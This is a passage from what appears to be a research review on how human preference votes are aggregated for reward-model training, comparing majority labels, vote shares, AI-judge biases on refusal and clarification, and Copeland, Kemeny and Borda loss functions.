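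If a test counts the majority label as correct, a model trained on majority labels has been trained for exactly that test. Suppose a reward model compares concise and thorough answers but can't distinguish two kinds of prompt. On 60% of prompts, 55% of people prefer the concise answer, and on the other 40%, 90% prefer the thorough one. With large panels, the concise answer wins the majority label on 60% of prompts but gets only 37% of individual votes.

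| Training target | Preferred answer | Agreement with majority labels | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Concise | 60% | 37% |
| Vote shares | Thorough | 40% | 63% |

The majority-trained model scores higher on the usual accuracy test even though most people would disagree with its choice. More often the two models choose the same answer, and they then get the same accuracy score even if one gives the majority's choice a probability of 60% and the other gives it 99%.

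Calibration tests can have the same bias. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split on many items will match the majority label on all of them with only 60% confidence, so a test against majority labels counts it as underconfident. On such a test in Kohli's experiment, majority training had a lower calibration error (0.036) than soft labels (0.098). When Kohli measured the error against the full distribution of votes instead, soft labels had the lower error (0.031, compared with 0.090 for majority training).

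This reversal didn't appear with Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's images, probably because annotators agree about most of them. When annotators agree, the majority label and the vote shares are nearly the same target, and the main fault of training on the majority label is that the model is overconfident when it is wrong.

AI judges create another bias. Zhang and colleagues asked one to compare the MultiPref responses, with ties allowed. It picked a winner in 74% of pairs that divided annotators and 73% of pairs where they agreed on a preference. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

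These preferences can affect a model's score on public benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always scored the complying answer higher. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify a vague request, and that response lost in five of them. A model trained to refuse or ask questions in such cases may therefore score lower, even if many people approve of that policy.

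### Few direct comparisons of the voting rules

*Differential Voting* is one of the few papers to compare loss functions designed for different voting rules. It tests Bradley–Terry training against losses meant to reproduce Copeland scores and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual votes. The experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how much the choice of loss matters for real annotations.

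The proposed Copeland loss may also not produce Copeland scores. For each label it uses

−y · s(d) + (λ/2)d²

where d is the reward margin, y is 1 or −1 depending on which response the annotator chose, and s rises from −1 to 1. As s approaches a sudden step and the penalty becomes small, each pair's effect on the total is proportional to the size of its majority. Minimising the loss then gives Kemeny's ranking.

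The two rules differ in the earlier seven-person cycle with the rankings split 3–2–2. Copeland gives a three-way tie, while the loss ranks A first, then B, then C, because that ranking agrees with 13 of the 21 pairwise votes and no other ranking agrees with more than 11.

Experiments that follow human judgments through to selected answers or a trained policy generally compare two targets at a time. Fang and colleagues tested vote shares against majority labels, Bansal and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons, and Whitfill and Slocum tested payment-based gaps against ordinary preferences. None tested Borda, Copeland and mean targets together.

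In most of the datasets in these studies, annotators also compared only two responses at a time. Borda and Copeland always agree on the order of two responses, so any difference must come from the size of the margins or from how the reward model generalises. CoVal would allow a better test, because about 17 people ranked each set of four responses. A developer could train one reward model on Borda scores and another on Copeland scores, then ask new annotators to judge the resulting policies. Including the mean would also require ratings of the same responses.
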